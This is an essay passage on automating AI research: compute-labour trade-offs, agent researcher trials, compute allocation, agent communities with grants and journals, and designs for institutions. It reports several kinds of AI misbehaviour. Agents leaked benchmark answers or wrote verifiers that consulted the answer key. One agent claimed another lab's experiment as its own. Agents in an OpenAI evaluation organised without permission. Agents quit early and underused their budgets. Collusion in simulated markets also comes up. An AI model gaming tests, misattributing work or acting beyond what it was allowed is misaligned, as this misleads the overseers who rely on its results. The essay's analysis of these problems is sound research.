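The interviewers spoke to only five people, all of whom they already knew, and Forethought thinks this sample best represents researchers who expect fast progress. The scenario is also generous because it gives the company free chips to run its 900-fold workforce. A real company might well have to take those chips from its experiments.

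### How much labour can replace compute

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. The usual choice here has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

*Q* = [*aE*ʳ + (1 − *a*)*L*ʳ]¹ᐟʳ, with *r* = (σ − 1)/σ.

*Q* is research output, *E* is compute for experiments, and *L* is research labour from people or agents. The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. The inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes *Q* = *E*ᵃ*L*¹⁻ᵃ.

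In an illustrative example, both inputs and today's output equal 1, the inputs have equal weight (*a* = 0.5), and labour then increases.

| Change from today | Complements (σ = 0.5) | In between (σ = 1) | Substitutes (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 times the labour | 1.9 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 900 times the labour | 2.0 | 30 | 240 |
| 900 times the labour, twice the compute | 4.0 | 42 | 247 |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) is 0.5, adding labour can at most double a company's output, and 30 times the labour achieves nearly all of that gain. The company then needs more chips, because doubling its compute doubles its output again. If σ is 2, 900 times the labour produces 240 times the output, and doubling the compute as well adds less than 3%.

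Complements can still allow a large speed-up if σ is close to 1. At σ = 0.75, the same workforce raises output about sixfold, and no larger workforce could raise it more than eightfold. The interviewees' range of 2 to 20 times corresponds to σ from 0.5 to about 0.93, all within the range for complements. The comparison is loose because the interviewees were estimating the pace of AI progress, which also depends on whether ideas get harder to find.

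The value of σ also affects how a company should divide its chips between agents and experiments. Suppose the best split is initially half and half, and agents then become 100 times as productive per chip. If σ is 2, the company should give 99% of its chips to agents. If σ is 0.5, it should cut the agents' share to about 9%, because a few agents can now run all the experiments. The 100-fold rise at OpenAI looks more like the first case, where agents substitute easily for experiments. But it might only mean that coding agents had recently become good enough to use, and a first wave of adoption is weak evidence of how the split will change later.

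### Evidence for and against a compute limit

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If compute and labour were complements, the companies should have spent a growing share of their research money on people, who would otherwise have become the bottleneck. They did not, so the two appear to be substitutes in a model based on the amount of compute.

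Their second model counts experiments near the size of the largest current models. Those experiments became more expensive as models grew, and the companies put more of their money into compute, as they would if labour and experiments were complements. Whitfill and Wu's first published estimates of σ were 2.58 in the first model and −0.10 in the second. In theory σ cannot be negative, but the second estimate was within the margin of error of zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

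So the answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need to know about a large model from small experiments. The data can't settle this because they cover four companies, don't separate researchers from other staff, and rest on the assumption that the ratio of research compute to training compute was the same at every company and in every year.

A thought experiment about "slow corporations" supports the optimists. It compares three imaginary companies with the same total amount of compute, 10 million years of work by one high-end chip:

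| Company | Researchers | Time | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 800 of average quality for an AI company | 1 week | 500 million |
| Normal | 4,000 of similar quality to today's | 1 year | 10 million |
| Automated | 200,000 as good as the world's best 100 | 50 years | 200,000 |

Most people expect the slow company to achieve far less than the normal one, even though it has just as much compute. Supporters argue that if losing labour does that much damage, gaining labour should help a great deal, so the automated company should far outpace the normal one. Otherwise, today's companies would have to be exactly at the point where more labour stops helping. Supporters think this would be a strange coincidence, because the compute available to AI researchers has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without labour or compute ever becoming useless.

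The formula shows why this isn't decisive. The slow company has 1/260 of the normal company's labour, and the automated one has 2,500 times as much, before counting quality. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, the slow company produces less than 1% as much as the normal one, while the automated company produces only twice as much. Both results can be true if today's companies have roughly the right balance of people and chips. They might, since managers try to spend each extra dollar where it helps most. Supporters answer that money can't buy much faster or much better researchers, so companies today may have less labour than they would like.

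Critics also reply that a company with a handful of staff and a huge number of chips would organise its research differently if it had always worked that way, so imagining it suddenly placed in today's industry exaggerates how much the missing labour hurts. They add that total compute may be the wrong measure. If researchers learn mainly from experiments near the size of the largest models, the number of these they can run has grown far less than their compute has. Optimists answer that an automated company could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments close to that size, instead of training the largest model it could.

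Competition between companies offers a rough test of whether compute limits progress. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The essay concludes that clever methods probably can't make up for a tenfold gap. It also notes that OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, produced many of the most notable innovations. However, DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on at least some tests with a fraction of OpenAI's training compute. The comparison is only weak evidence that compute limits progress, because companies with more chips can also afford to pay researchers more.

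More recent work hasn't settled the matter. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) says that experimental compute could be a strong complement to labour but leaves it out of its model. AI companies could learn more by randomly giving some teams extra researchers and others extra compute. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a cheaper method, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

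### When agents left compute unspent

All these arguments assume that agents can do a researcher's job. Kirgis and colleagues, a group led from Princeton University, tested this by giving agents the main questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question concerned the personalities that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data.

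Agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each of two questions, including a one-day extension. They had $3,000 of model time, separate credits for running experiments, and access to the open web. The researchers who wrote the original papers helped set the budgets, then graded the results as they would conference submissions. They rejected both results, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

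The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and the graders found the agents' opening hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. But the agents then dropped ambitious ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of starting again.

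The agent working on personalities spent just over a third of its model budget and the other agent about 40%, although both could check their spending at any time and had instructions to use what remained. One declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

Compute was not the obstacle for these two projects. The graders objected to the choice of data and the reasoning, and Kirgis and colleagues doubt that a bigger budget would have changed much. This is evidence against the view that a company with enough chips could automate open-ended research now. But it doesn't refute the Forethought interviewees, who were imagining agents as capable as their colleagues. An agent with better judgement would probably have needed more compute, because it would have had an idea worth testing on a large scale. Compute may therefore become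 the main limit only once agents' judgement is no longer the problem.

The later run with GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same question about tabular data, failed in a different way. The agents used up their $3,000 budget with nearly 100 hours left. They spent most of it moving from one hypothesis to the next and had only a few hundred dollars left when they started writing the paper. Compute did run out in this case, but largely because the agents planned badly. A company that gave thousands of such agents free access to its chips could soon run short of compute for the same reason, so it would need a person or a better agent to control how much they use.

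Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon run out of control. The team plans to repeat the test with newer models, including Claude Opus 5. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, members of the team list compute as a possible bottleneck once agents overcome their current weaknesses.

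Agents already do much better on tasks with a measurable goal, such as making a model train faster. How much this helps a company depends on how much of its progress comes from such tasks. If most of it does, compute could already be the tighter limit.

### Who chooses the questions

A company's owners decide what to use its compute for, however much it has. *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing "credits" to start projects. People close to the company said that executives had often refused requests from researchers who didn't work on large language models, or had granted too little to test the idea properly. Teams working on image and video models felt neglected because their projects mattered less to ChatGPT. OpenAI responded that combining research with real products speeds up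 feedback and strengthens the science.

An automated researcher would not end this competition for credits. The agent might write the request or argue for the project better, but the chips would still go to the work that the executives prefer. (Researchers have also built agent communities that award compute grants to one another, though there too somebody has to supply the compute.)

Companies can decide much faster than grant panels, whose decisions took almost a year in the Australian medical round. An executive who controls the chips can approve a project as soon as the request arrives and add compute the next week if the first results look good. The executive can also end a project just as quickly, and an agent working on the company's chips lacks even the partial protection from changing research fashions that a five-year grant gives a scientist.

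The number of independent funders matters too. If each funder independently has a 5% chance of backing an unusual idea, a scientist who tries ten of them has about a 40% chance that at least one will agree. A researcher inside a single company has only a 5% chance. Real funders often share tastes, which narrows the gap, but it is still easier to get a second opinion from another funder than from one's own employer.

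Changing employers only partly solves this problem. Epoch AI counts five companies at the frontier of AI compute in late 2025, and their commercial incentives favour similar work. Fortune reports that newer AI start-ups lack access to very large computing clusters. A researcher who leaves to work freely on a neglected idea may therefore lack the compute to test it.

Owners also control what outsiders learn. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI advertised how GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, saving researchers several weeks, but didn't mention this in the 81-page document on the new models' capabilities and risks. A more serious allegation is that OpenAI was reluctant to publish studies that might show AI in a bad light. Tom Cunningham, then an economist at the company and later the lead author of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, told colleagues this by email,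 according to a report relayed by the trade publication Capacity. That account is second-hand, but AI companies do have an incentive to withhold such studies. An automated researcher has no career to damage by publishing bad news, but it also can't resign and publish the results elsewhere.

Companies sometimes publish a model's results without releasing the model itself. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Mathematicians can read the manuscripts and, with enough effort, check them. But they can't put their own questions to the model unless OpenAI lets them, so the company decides which branches of mathematics benefit next. A university department with a brilliant new mathematician would also choose what to publish, but mathematicians elsewhere could write to that person or hire them.

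Access to the strongest AI systems affects research on AI itself. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. There may be good safety reasons for this limit, but it means that outsiders who want to measure how far AI research has been automated must either ask the developer for special access or use a weaker model. Epoch AI argues that companies with more compute can also run more copies of the best models on their own research, which could widen their lead even if their rivals' share of the chips stays the same.

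Concentration has some advantages. A single owner can stop ten teams from running the same expensive experiment and fund one large project that a cautious committee would have split into small awards. Whether this speeds up research depends on how well the owner chooses, because a mistaken priority holds back every agent in the company.

Anyone with money can rent chips, which partly eases these constraints. SpaceX, for example, now rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. University laboratories can also rent chips and choose their own questions, but most would have to pay out of grants.

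## Agent populations that run on grants, review and reputation

In a company with a few dozen projects, an executive can decide which ones get chips. When thousands of agents share one pool of compute, somebody has to set up a procedure, and some developers have copied one from science. In *A Society of Researchers*, Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) of Transformer Lab in Canada describe a system they built called Research City, in which AI agents write grant proposals for other agents to judge. Its agents have mainly studied AI models, so their experiments need computing but no physical laboratory.

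Asaria and colleagues expect any large population of agents to organise itself, as agents in an OpenAI evaluation did without permission in July 2026, and they would rather design the organisation in advance. They reject two simpler arrangements. The first is a planner, a supervising agent that directs all the others, because it would have to know beforehand which questions will be fruitful. The second is a swarm, in which agents share a workspace without rules, because they argue that swarms duplicate work and tend to herd.

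### How Research City hands out compute

Principal investigators are the agents that apply for grants. Each has a lasting identity, a memory of its own work and a place in a lab, and its designers give it a tolerance for risk and one of three roles. Mavericks propose risky work, followers extend directions that already show results, and sceptics propose replications and stress tests. All funding comes from a single pool of credit, measured in dollars of compute. Credit is the only scarce resource, because writing and judging proposals takes little compute compared with running experiments.

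A human "mayor" controls the pool. A funding round works like this:

1. The mayor issues a call with a research brief, a budget and a time horizon, and chooses which labs receive it. The system sets the budget aside from the pool.
2. Every principal investigator in those labs decides whether to apply. It writes either a proposal, with a method and a budget, or a refusal that argues against doing the work. The system keeps the refusals, which tell the mayor how the population assessed the call.
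3. Three AI judges score each proposal separately. One asks whether the method supports the claim, another whether the work is worth its cost, and the third whether it is a bet worth taking.
4. The system funds the best-scoring proposals that the call's budget can cover and puts any leftover credit back in the pool.
5. Each funded principal investigator directs a group of about a hundred agents, which carry out the project and deliver a report that records the source of every number.
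6. Sceptics can then apply to replicate or refute the result. They compete for credit like everybody else and never exchange messages with the investigators whose work they check.

Principal investigators also present their results at occasional internal conferences. The gaps between conferences give labs time to try different approaches before everyone sees which one is ahead.

The mayor writes the calls for proposals, picks the labs that may answer them, writes the judges' instructions and sets the size of the funding pool. Nobody tells the agents acting as principal investigators what to work on, but they have roughly the freedom of a scientist choosing among the grants a funder has advertised.

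### The first grants

About ten thousand agents have done research in Research City, a few hundred of them as principal investigators. In the first several rounds, labs submitted about 150 proposals and won "a few tens" of grants. If that means about 30, one proposal in five succeeded, which is close to the success rate for human applicants. The mayor's budget sets this rate, so it isn't evidence of what agents are like. However, a rejected agent had wasted only a little compute, rather than the several weeks of work a human applicant would lose, and no person had to do anything between the opening of a call and the first project reports.

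The method judge and the value judge scored within a point of each other on average, on a 100-point scale. The boldness judge scored about twelve points lower. Either the agents propose little bold work or this judge is too harsh, and Asaria and colleagues suggest re-scoring the same proposals with different instructions to find out. Harshness alone would do little damage if the panel adds up its scores, because taking twelve points off every proposal doesn't change the ranking. A shortage of bold proposals would be more worrying, because the panel can only fund work that agents propose.

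The city's main result concerns pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from text. The mayor asked the labs to improve it without naming a method. After reading the literature, the labs converged on growth, which means training a small model and then enlarging it instead of training a large one from scratch. One lab measured a small gain but could not say whether to count the compute used to train the small model. Another found that the same kind of result led to two different conclusions about compute, depending on how the compute was counted.

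A lab that had not taken part in this early work then proposed to rebuild the whole training pipeline and count the compute used to train the small model as part of the large model's total. It reported that its grown model had 17% lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) than the same model trained from scratch, and reached that quality with about 30% less compute. Several labs that had not communicated with each other have tested the claim, and they do not all agree. The mayor has opened another call to settle it. Nobody outside Research City had reviewed the papers when Asaria and colleagues described them.

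The lab ran each version three times. The gap between the two methods was nearly a hundred times larger than the differences among the from-scratch runs, so a lucky run is an unlikely explanation. But repeating an experiment does not reveal a mistake in its design, because every repetition contains the same mistake. The lab's from-scratch model also performed quite differently from the earlier lab's, because the lab had assembled its own training text anew.

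Asaria and colleagues suspect that a planner would have had to realise in advance that the accounting was the problem, whereas Research City funded the lab that said so. This contrast may give the agents too much credit, because the mayor read the labs' papers and wrote each new call around the questions they had left open, which is a large part of what a good planner would do.

The city has also produced negative results. One lab found that widening a model late in training left it unusable, and another found that neither of its two remedies for a demographic bias worked. Credit goes to proposals, so a lab loses no credit when its experiment fails.

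In one project, an agent listed the jobs running on the shared computers, treated another lab's experiment as its own earlier work and cited the results. The rules kept the labs' identities separate, but all the labs ran on the same machines. A human scientist who did this might face a misconduct inquiry. The agent was probably confused about which files belonged to whom, but readers are still given a false claim about who did the work.

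### Cheap proposals and lasting reputations

One small call for proposals drew nearly a hundred. Asaria and colleagues describe this as proposal inflation and attribute it to how little effort a proposal takes to write, as the free-entry calculation for human grants would predict. Research City's design may add to the inflation. An agent that refuses a call must write a complete document explaining why, so refusing saves it little work.

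Inflation does less harm here than it would at a public funder, because the mayor can invite fewer labs and AI judges can read a hundred proposals without taking up a week of anyone's time. Asaria and colleagues are considering a charge per application, a cap per lab and a quick initial screening. A charge in credit would restore the limit that the effort of writing proposals used to impose. It would also bring back one of that limit's drawbacks, because a lab with little credit could afford fewer attempts.

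Cumulative advantage is so far only a prediction. Asaria and colleagues expect it "as soon as reputation affects funding", even if nobody is ambitious. If judges score a principal investigator higher for past success, its lab receives more compute, completes more projects and has a better record at the next call. The designers can prevent this by hiding reputations from the judges, but then the judges also can't see which labs do careful work. When the judges do see reputations, the design adds a lottery among the proposals close to the funding line. The definition of success also matters, because if only positive findings count, sceptics who do their job well will build up poor records.

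Reputation may also influence agents less than it influences people. Asaria and colleagues cite an experiment in which reputation sustained cooperation across generations of agents in only one of the three model families tested.

### A community that started its own journal

Research City's designers built in its grants, judges and conferences, but another community left more to its agents. For twelve weeks in 2026, 35 laboratories run by people let their agents share a preprint server and a chat workspace on the research platform alphaXiv. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, identifies the primary report as *A Society of AI Scientists*, which Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 co-authors released on 19 November. The figure of 936 in most accounts of the project is both the number of agents and the number of studies they wrote, which suggests that each study had its own agent.

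*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the experiment in detail. The experiment began with one laboratory and grew to five, then 35. The human operators provided hardware, budgets and research topics but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models. The agents mostly trained or tested small language models that anyone can download, so other agents could check a result by running the code. They exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created. A ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from.

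Operators set the budgets, so the main evidence from this community concerns review and reputation. Some of it is encouraging. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 publicly corrected something they had claimed before the paper came out. They made 32 such corrections, often within hours of announcing a result. Agents also cited negative results as often as positive ones once both earned the same credit, and only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Maier counts these among the good habits that appeared without being imposed, but the even citation of negative results seems partly due to a rule, since it accompanied a change in what earned credit.

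In the final week, one laboratory founded the *Journal of Agent Research*, with agents as authors, editors and referees. The journal handled 1,408 reviews for a total of $52.65, less than four cents each. When the credit to run the referees temporarily ran out, the agent serving as editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it found a serious fault in each. One program that was meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. One prompt contained the functions the model was supposed to discover. One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

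A hundred seconds after the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that the benchmark answers had leaked into it and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant. Researchers with no careers to protect may find it easy to admit mistakes, but developers also train these models to take criticism well. An agent that gives way so quickly might withdraw a sound paper after a mistaken objection.

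### Referees that run the code

The journal's text-only referees were much less useful than the editor who read the code. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. Those versions described the limitation, and the referees objected to the description. The editor concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

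A guest editor then tested the criticisms themselves, by turning 276 of them into scripts and running these on the authors' data. Of 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's headline conclusion. So did 24 of the 120 minor ones. A major objection was therefore about as likely to be fatal as not, and one minor objection in five turned out to be fatal after all. An editor with only the referees' reports would have had trouble sorting them. (These figures count criticisms, and several may concern the same paper, so they do not mean that half the papers were wrong.)

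Running the code could not establish what a result meant. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect, which is a basic statistical mistake. The journal flagged exaggerated claims in about three-quarters of its submissions. Agents once plotted thousands of errors caused by a limit on how often they could call a model, and presented the graph as showing a "collapse" of self-improvement.

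Peer review had thus returned in a form that took very little effort, and it did not work well. Nobody in this community had to wait months for a referee, but reliable checks, which required running code and thinking carefully about the output, remained scarce.

### New papers, familiar ideas

The project's authors compared 202 of the agents' studies with human preprints from the same months. Two of Google's Gemini models read the papers without authors' names and marked them out of ten. The mean scores come from iXBT's *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian news report:

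| Criterion | Agents' studies | Human preprints |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Fit between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

There is some reason to doubt the high marks in the first two rows. The judges read only the text, and 21 text-only judge configurations in the same project failed a simple test involving papers with scrambled words. The score of 9.32 for keeping claims within the evidence is also hard to reconcile with the exaggeration that a journal found in three-quarters of its submissions. According to Maier, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replication. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. If the scores are valid, they therefore favour one laboratory's procedure rather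 than agents in general.

A second comparison found a much larger gap in originality. It covered 125 of the agents' studies on continual learning, their most popular subject, and 166 papers on the same subject from major conferences. Continual learning is about how a model can keep learning without forgetting what it knew. Of the human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, a phenomenon or a benchmark, and 76% proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method. The figures for the agents' studies were 20% and 11%. In most of their studies, the agents only diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves.

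This comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage because conferences pick papers partly for their novelty, while the agents' studies had passed no such selection. The fairer comparison with preprints shows a novelty gap of only 0.4 points, though it relies on weaker judges. The true gap is probably somewhere between the two. iXBT reports that the project's researchers also noticed that agents often chose familiar topics or small variations on existing tests, and that people still had to go through the studies to find the ones that mattered. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) likewise reports that the agents' research was rigorous but still needed human guidance.

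In controlled trials within the project, agents that could see one another's scores herded around an early leader instead of exploring. Requarth blames the narrowing of human science on a system that rewards safe, quick output, but these agents herded without any tenure review to pass. Career pressure therefore can't be the whole explanation for herding, although it may well make it worse. The test isn't perfectly clean, because the agents learned from papers that career-minded scientists wrote, and people chose their general topics.

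Agents also crowd together without seeing one another's work, because they start with similar ideas. Asaria and colleagues cite a study in which only about 5% of 4,000 research ideas from language models were not duplicates, and another that found models from different families surprisingly similar. Buying agents from several companies therefore adds less variety than one might hope. This similarity also weakens peer review. In the alphaXiv community, many agents ran on the same families of models, and Maier notes that they shared blind spots. Agreement among four such referees may therefore be little better evidence than one referee's opinion.

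Herding is easier to fix among agents than among people. A designer can hide the scores from agents, or delay the conferences as Research City does, whereas human scientists would hear the results from colleagues. But hiding results also delays everyone in building on the good ones, and the alphaXiv agents were already weak at building on earlier work. Their citation chains were no deeper than chance would produce.

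### Does the organisation help?

Grants and review might be justified if they led to better research. The best test is to give the same agents the same compute under different forms of organisation. Asaria and colleagues have not yet done this for Research City, but they cite one small precedent. In *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2025), Liu and colleagues organised 16 agents into a network with principal investigators, review panels and reputations. The network produced better and more novel findings than independent agents did on the same budget. This is evidence that some organisation is better than none, at least for 16 agents, but it doesn't show which part of the organisation helped or how well a planner would have done.

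In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) compare a loosely organised group of AI agents with centrally directed systems. The group consists of six agents, built on models from three companies, in an environment called Station. The agents choose their own research directions, run experiments, write to one another and publish papers in an internal archive. Each new agent first works alone for a while, without access to the others' findings.

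Du and Chung gave agents the research questions from three papers presented at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, but withheld the findings. Before the runs began, they divided each paper's findings into ten to twelve parts, then counted how many the agents rediscovered. All the systems had the same total time for experiments. Station recovered 62.7% of the parts on average. AI Scientist-v2, which has a central controller, recovered between 14.4% and 20.6%, depending on the model it used. Codex Multiagent-v2, in which a root agent hands out tasks, recovered 15.4%.

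The gap is large, but central planning may not have caused it. Station mixed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, while each version of AI Scientist-v2 relied on one. The agents had equal time for experiments but may not have used equal compute to think. Chung also co-wrote one of the three papers, and Station did best on that one. Du and Chung leave open how much each part of Station contributed.

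Station's results also suggest that some friction may help research. Du and Chung worried that agents left to themselves would drop hard questions for easier ones, so they added two bureaucratic requirements. Each agent must send a proposal to a Supervisor, another agent, and commit to the project for a minimum period. It can change direction only with permission, which the Supervisor rarely gives. Every 50 rounds, agents must also stop and answer questions about whether their work is worth pursuing. When Du and Chung removed both requirements, recovery on one task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, and the average project became shorter.

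The Supervisor and the periodic reviews may therefore have made these agents better researchers. Du and Chung removed the two together, so either could be responsible, and they ran this test on only one task. Even without them, Station recovered far more than the centrally directed systems, none of which got past 20% on the same task, so most of its lead must come from something else.

The extra rules did not give the agents good research taste. A researcher who co-wrote the paper behind that task rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond its findings, and gave three-quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5 because they dwelt on minor details. In another task, agents kept trying to improve a network's memory score when the interesting question was how the memory worked. Agents may favor work that a score can quickly reward, much as scientists awaiting tenure are tempted by work they can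 publish quickly.

Other designs dispense with the central planner as well. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents form teams as they go and consult a shared record of proposals, experiments, failures and the best result so far. The paper reports better performance than earlier systems in several sciences. The shared record might encourage the herding that visible scores caused on alphaXiv, since every agent can see which approach has worked best so far, but it could also save agents from repeating past failures.

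| Community | Who decides what agents work on | What its developers compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Research City | Agents propose, AI judges award compute, a human writes the calls | Nothing yet |
| alphaXiv community | Agents, within topics and budgets set by operators | Human papers |
| Liu and colleagues' network | Principal investigators, with review panels and reputation | Independent agents on the same budget |
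| Station | Agents, held to their proposals by a Supervisor | Centrally directed systems with equal experiment time |
| AutoScientists | Agents, using a shared record | Earlier AI systems |

None of these studies compares competition for grants with both a planner and an unorganised group under the same compute budget. Asaria and colleagues say they built Research City partly to allow such a comparison, since a planner or a swarm could receive the same calls and the same credit. They intend to have AI reviewers score all the papers and people read the best ones. They would also measure how varied the funded projects are, how well the panel's scores predict later reviews, and how many results each dollar of credit produces.

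### Do the frictions have to return?

Research City shows that agents can work with calls for proposals, rejections and replication, but not that they need them, because its designers deliberately copied human science. ClawdLab, which Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*, is also deliberately modelled on human science. Its agents work in labs as principal investigators, analysts, scouts, critics or synthesisers. If several teams copy the same model, the similarity between their systems is not evidence that the model is unavoidable.

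The alphaXiv agents had more freedom, and as far as the published accounts show, nobody had set them up to start a journal. But they worked on a preprint server, produced papers and had learned from a great deal of writing about how science works, so a journal was the obvious thing to imitate. Agents that had never read about peer review might have checked their results in some other way, but nobody can test this with today's models.

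Agents that share a limited pool of compute still need to ration it and check one another's work. But written proposals and named principal investigators are human ways of doing this, and a different design could drop them. Herding appeared in trials when agents saw one another's scores, so it probably depends more on what information agents can see than on grants or journals.

Agents could keep all of science's institutions and still lose far less time to them than people do. Human applicants spend weeks on a proposal and wait months for a decision. In the agent communities, a proposal costs little and a review costs a few cents. The larger danger is that a fast, cheap institution makes poor decisions, as the text-only referees did.

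### Rules designed for agents

If human institutions return mainly because designers copy them, better ones may be possible. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, argues that scientific institutions developed around researchers who need time and effort to produce a paper, have a reputation to protect and judge one another's work partly independently. Agents can write papers in bulk, their operators can copy or replace them, and they may all make the same mistake. Making such agents authors and referees does not solve the underlying problem.

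Törnberg, of the University of Amsterdam, proposes seven principles drawn from research on how communities manage shared resources and how groups arrive at reliable knowledge.

| Principle | Possible rule for agent science | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal contributions | Operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others | Superficial reviews and collusion |
| Accountable authority | Editors keep their powers only if they perform well, and authors can appeal | Editors play safe, or an established group holds on to power |
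| Separate functions | One process judges whether a claim is sound, another how much attention it deserves | The two processes may be hard to coordinate |
| Independent perspectives | Reviewers come from different operators and model families and judge before seeing other reviews | Different models may still share errors |
| Criticism and correction | Publication is provisional, and replications and challenges earn rewards | Pointless or strategic challenges |
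| Human direction | People set the goals, agents choose the methods, and rewards follow confirmed progress | Agents pursue what is easy to measure |
| Learning and adaptation | Designers test rules experimentally and revise them | Agents develop habits that get round the rules |

The principle of human direction would change grants the most. A traditional panel judges together which problems matter, whether an approach is promising and whether the applicant is capable. Törnberg suggests that people should choose and fund only the goals, leaving agents to explore rival approaches. Rewarding confirmed progress would make many proposals unnecessary, but agents have no savings, so someone would still have to provide compute before there was any progress to reward. A funder could give every approach a small amount and add more as results come in. It would then have to decide quickly and often,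 and approaches that got lucky early could gain a cumulative advantage.

Requiring authors to review is attractive because reviewing capacity then grows with submissions. The alphaXiv experience suggests that capacity is easier to achieve than quality. An operator can earn many review credits by submitting text-only reviews that cost four cents each and have little value. Törnberg anticipates this and suggests reviewing the reviews. A stricter rule might give credit only to reviewers who have run the code, which would make reviewing more expensive and also more useful.

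Törnberg wants the people or organisations that operate agents to answer for what the agents do, because an agent can be copied or restarted under a new name. But operators do have careers and rivals, so once reputations belong to them, they have the usual reasons to submit too many papers and to review their friends' papers leniently.

Törnberg also proposes experiments that would be almost impossible with people. Researchers could give different rules to groups of agents with the same models, tasks and resources. One experiment might compare compulsory with voluntary reviewing, and another might compare referees who judge alone with referees who discuss the paper first. Testing rules in combination would show whether rules that work separately interfere with each other. Researchers could measure the results with problems that have known answers, papers with planted errors and replication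 by outsiders. Törnberg would separately measure whether the agents stayed within the goals and limits that people had set, because a more productive group might also be less obedient.

Some evidence suggests that enforced rules affect agents more than instructions do. Asaria and colleagues cite an experiment with simulated markets in which an enforced governance system cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%. Written instructions not to collude did not reliably reduce it. The result may not carry over to science, though referees and applicants can also collude.

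Törnberg has begun to apply his principles in MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI agents that he runs. According to Torres, software enforces five rules without an editor-in-chief, agents earn publishing credits only through reviews that an editor judges adequate, and referees come from different model families where possible. Anyone can download a log of every submission, review and decision, so outsiders can check whether agents start trading favourable reviews. Törnberg has not yet reported how agents behave under these rules, or whether they produce more reliable papers than they would under an ordinary journal's rules.

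## Checking the results

A four-cent review doesn't establish whether a paper is right, and other researchers can't safely build on the paper until someone does. Agents have made papers much cheaper to write but have not cut the cost of checking them as much. The gap is clearest in AI research, mathematics and theoretical physics, where an automated researcher can go from a question to a finished manuscript without a laboratory.

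### How a backlog forms

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows why a few extra papers can cause long delays. Suppose that papers arrive at an average rate of λ a week and reviewers can check μ a week. If λ is smaller than μ, the average time between a paper's arrival and the end of its check is

*W* = 1/(μ − λ).

With a capacity of 10 papers a week, the formula gives these results:

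| Papers arriving per week | Average time in the system | Average number of papers in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 weeks | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 weeks | 4 |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 weeks | 99 |
| 12 | Keeps growing | Grows by 2 a week |

Increasing arrivals from 8 papers a week to 9.5, a rise of less than a fifth, makes the average time four times as long. Above 10, the backlog grows without limit. At 12 arrivals a week, it would reach about 100 papers after a year, and a new paper would then wait about ten weeks.

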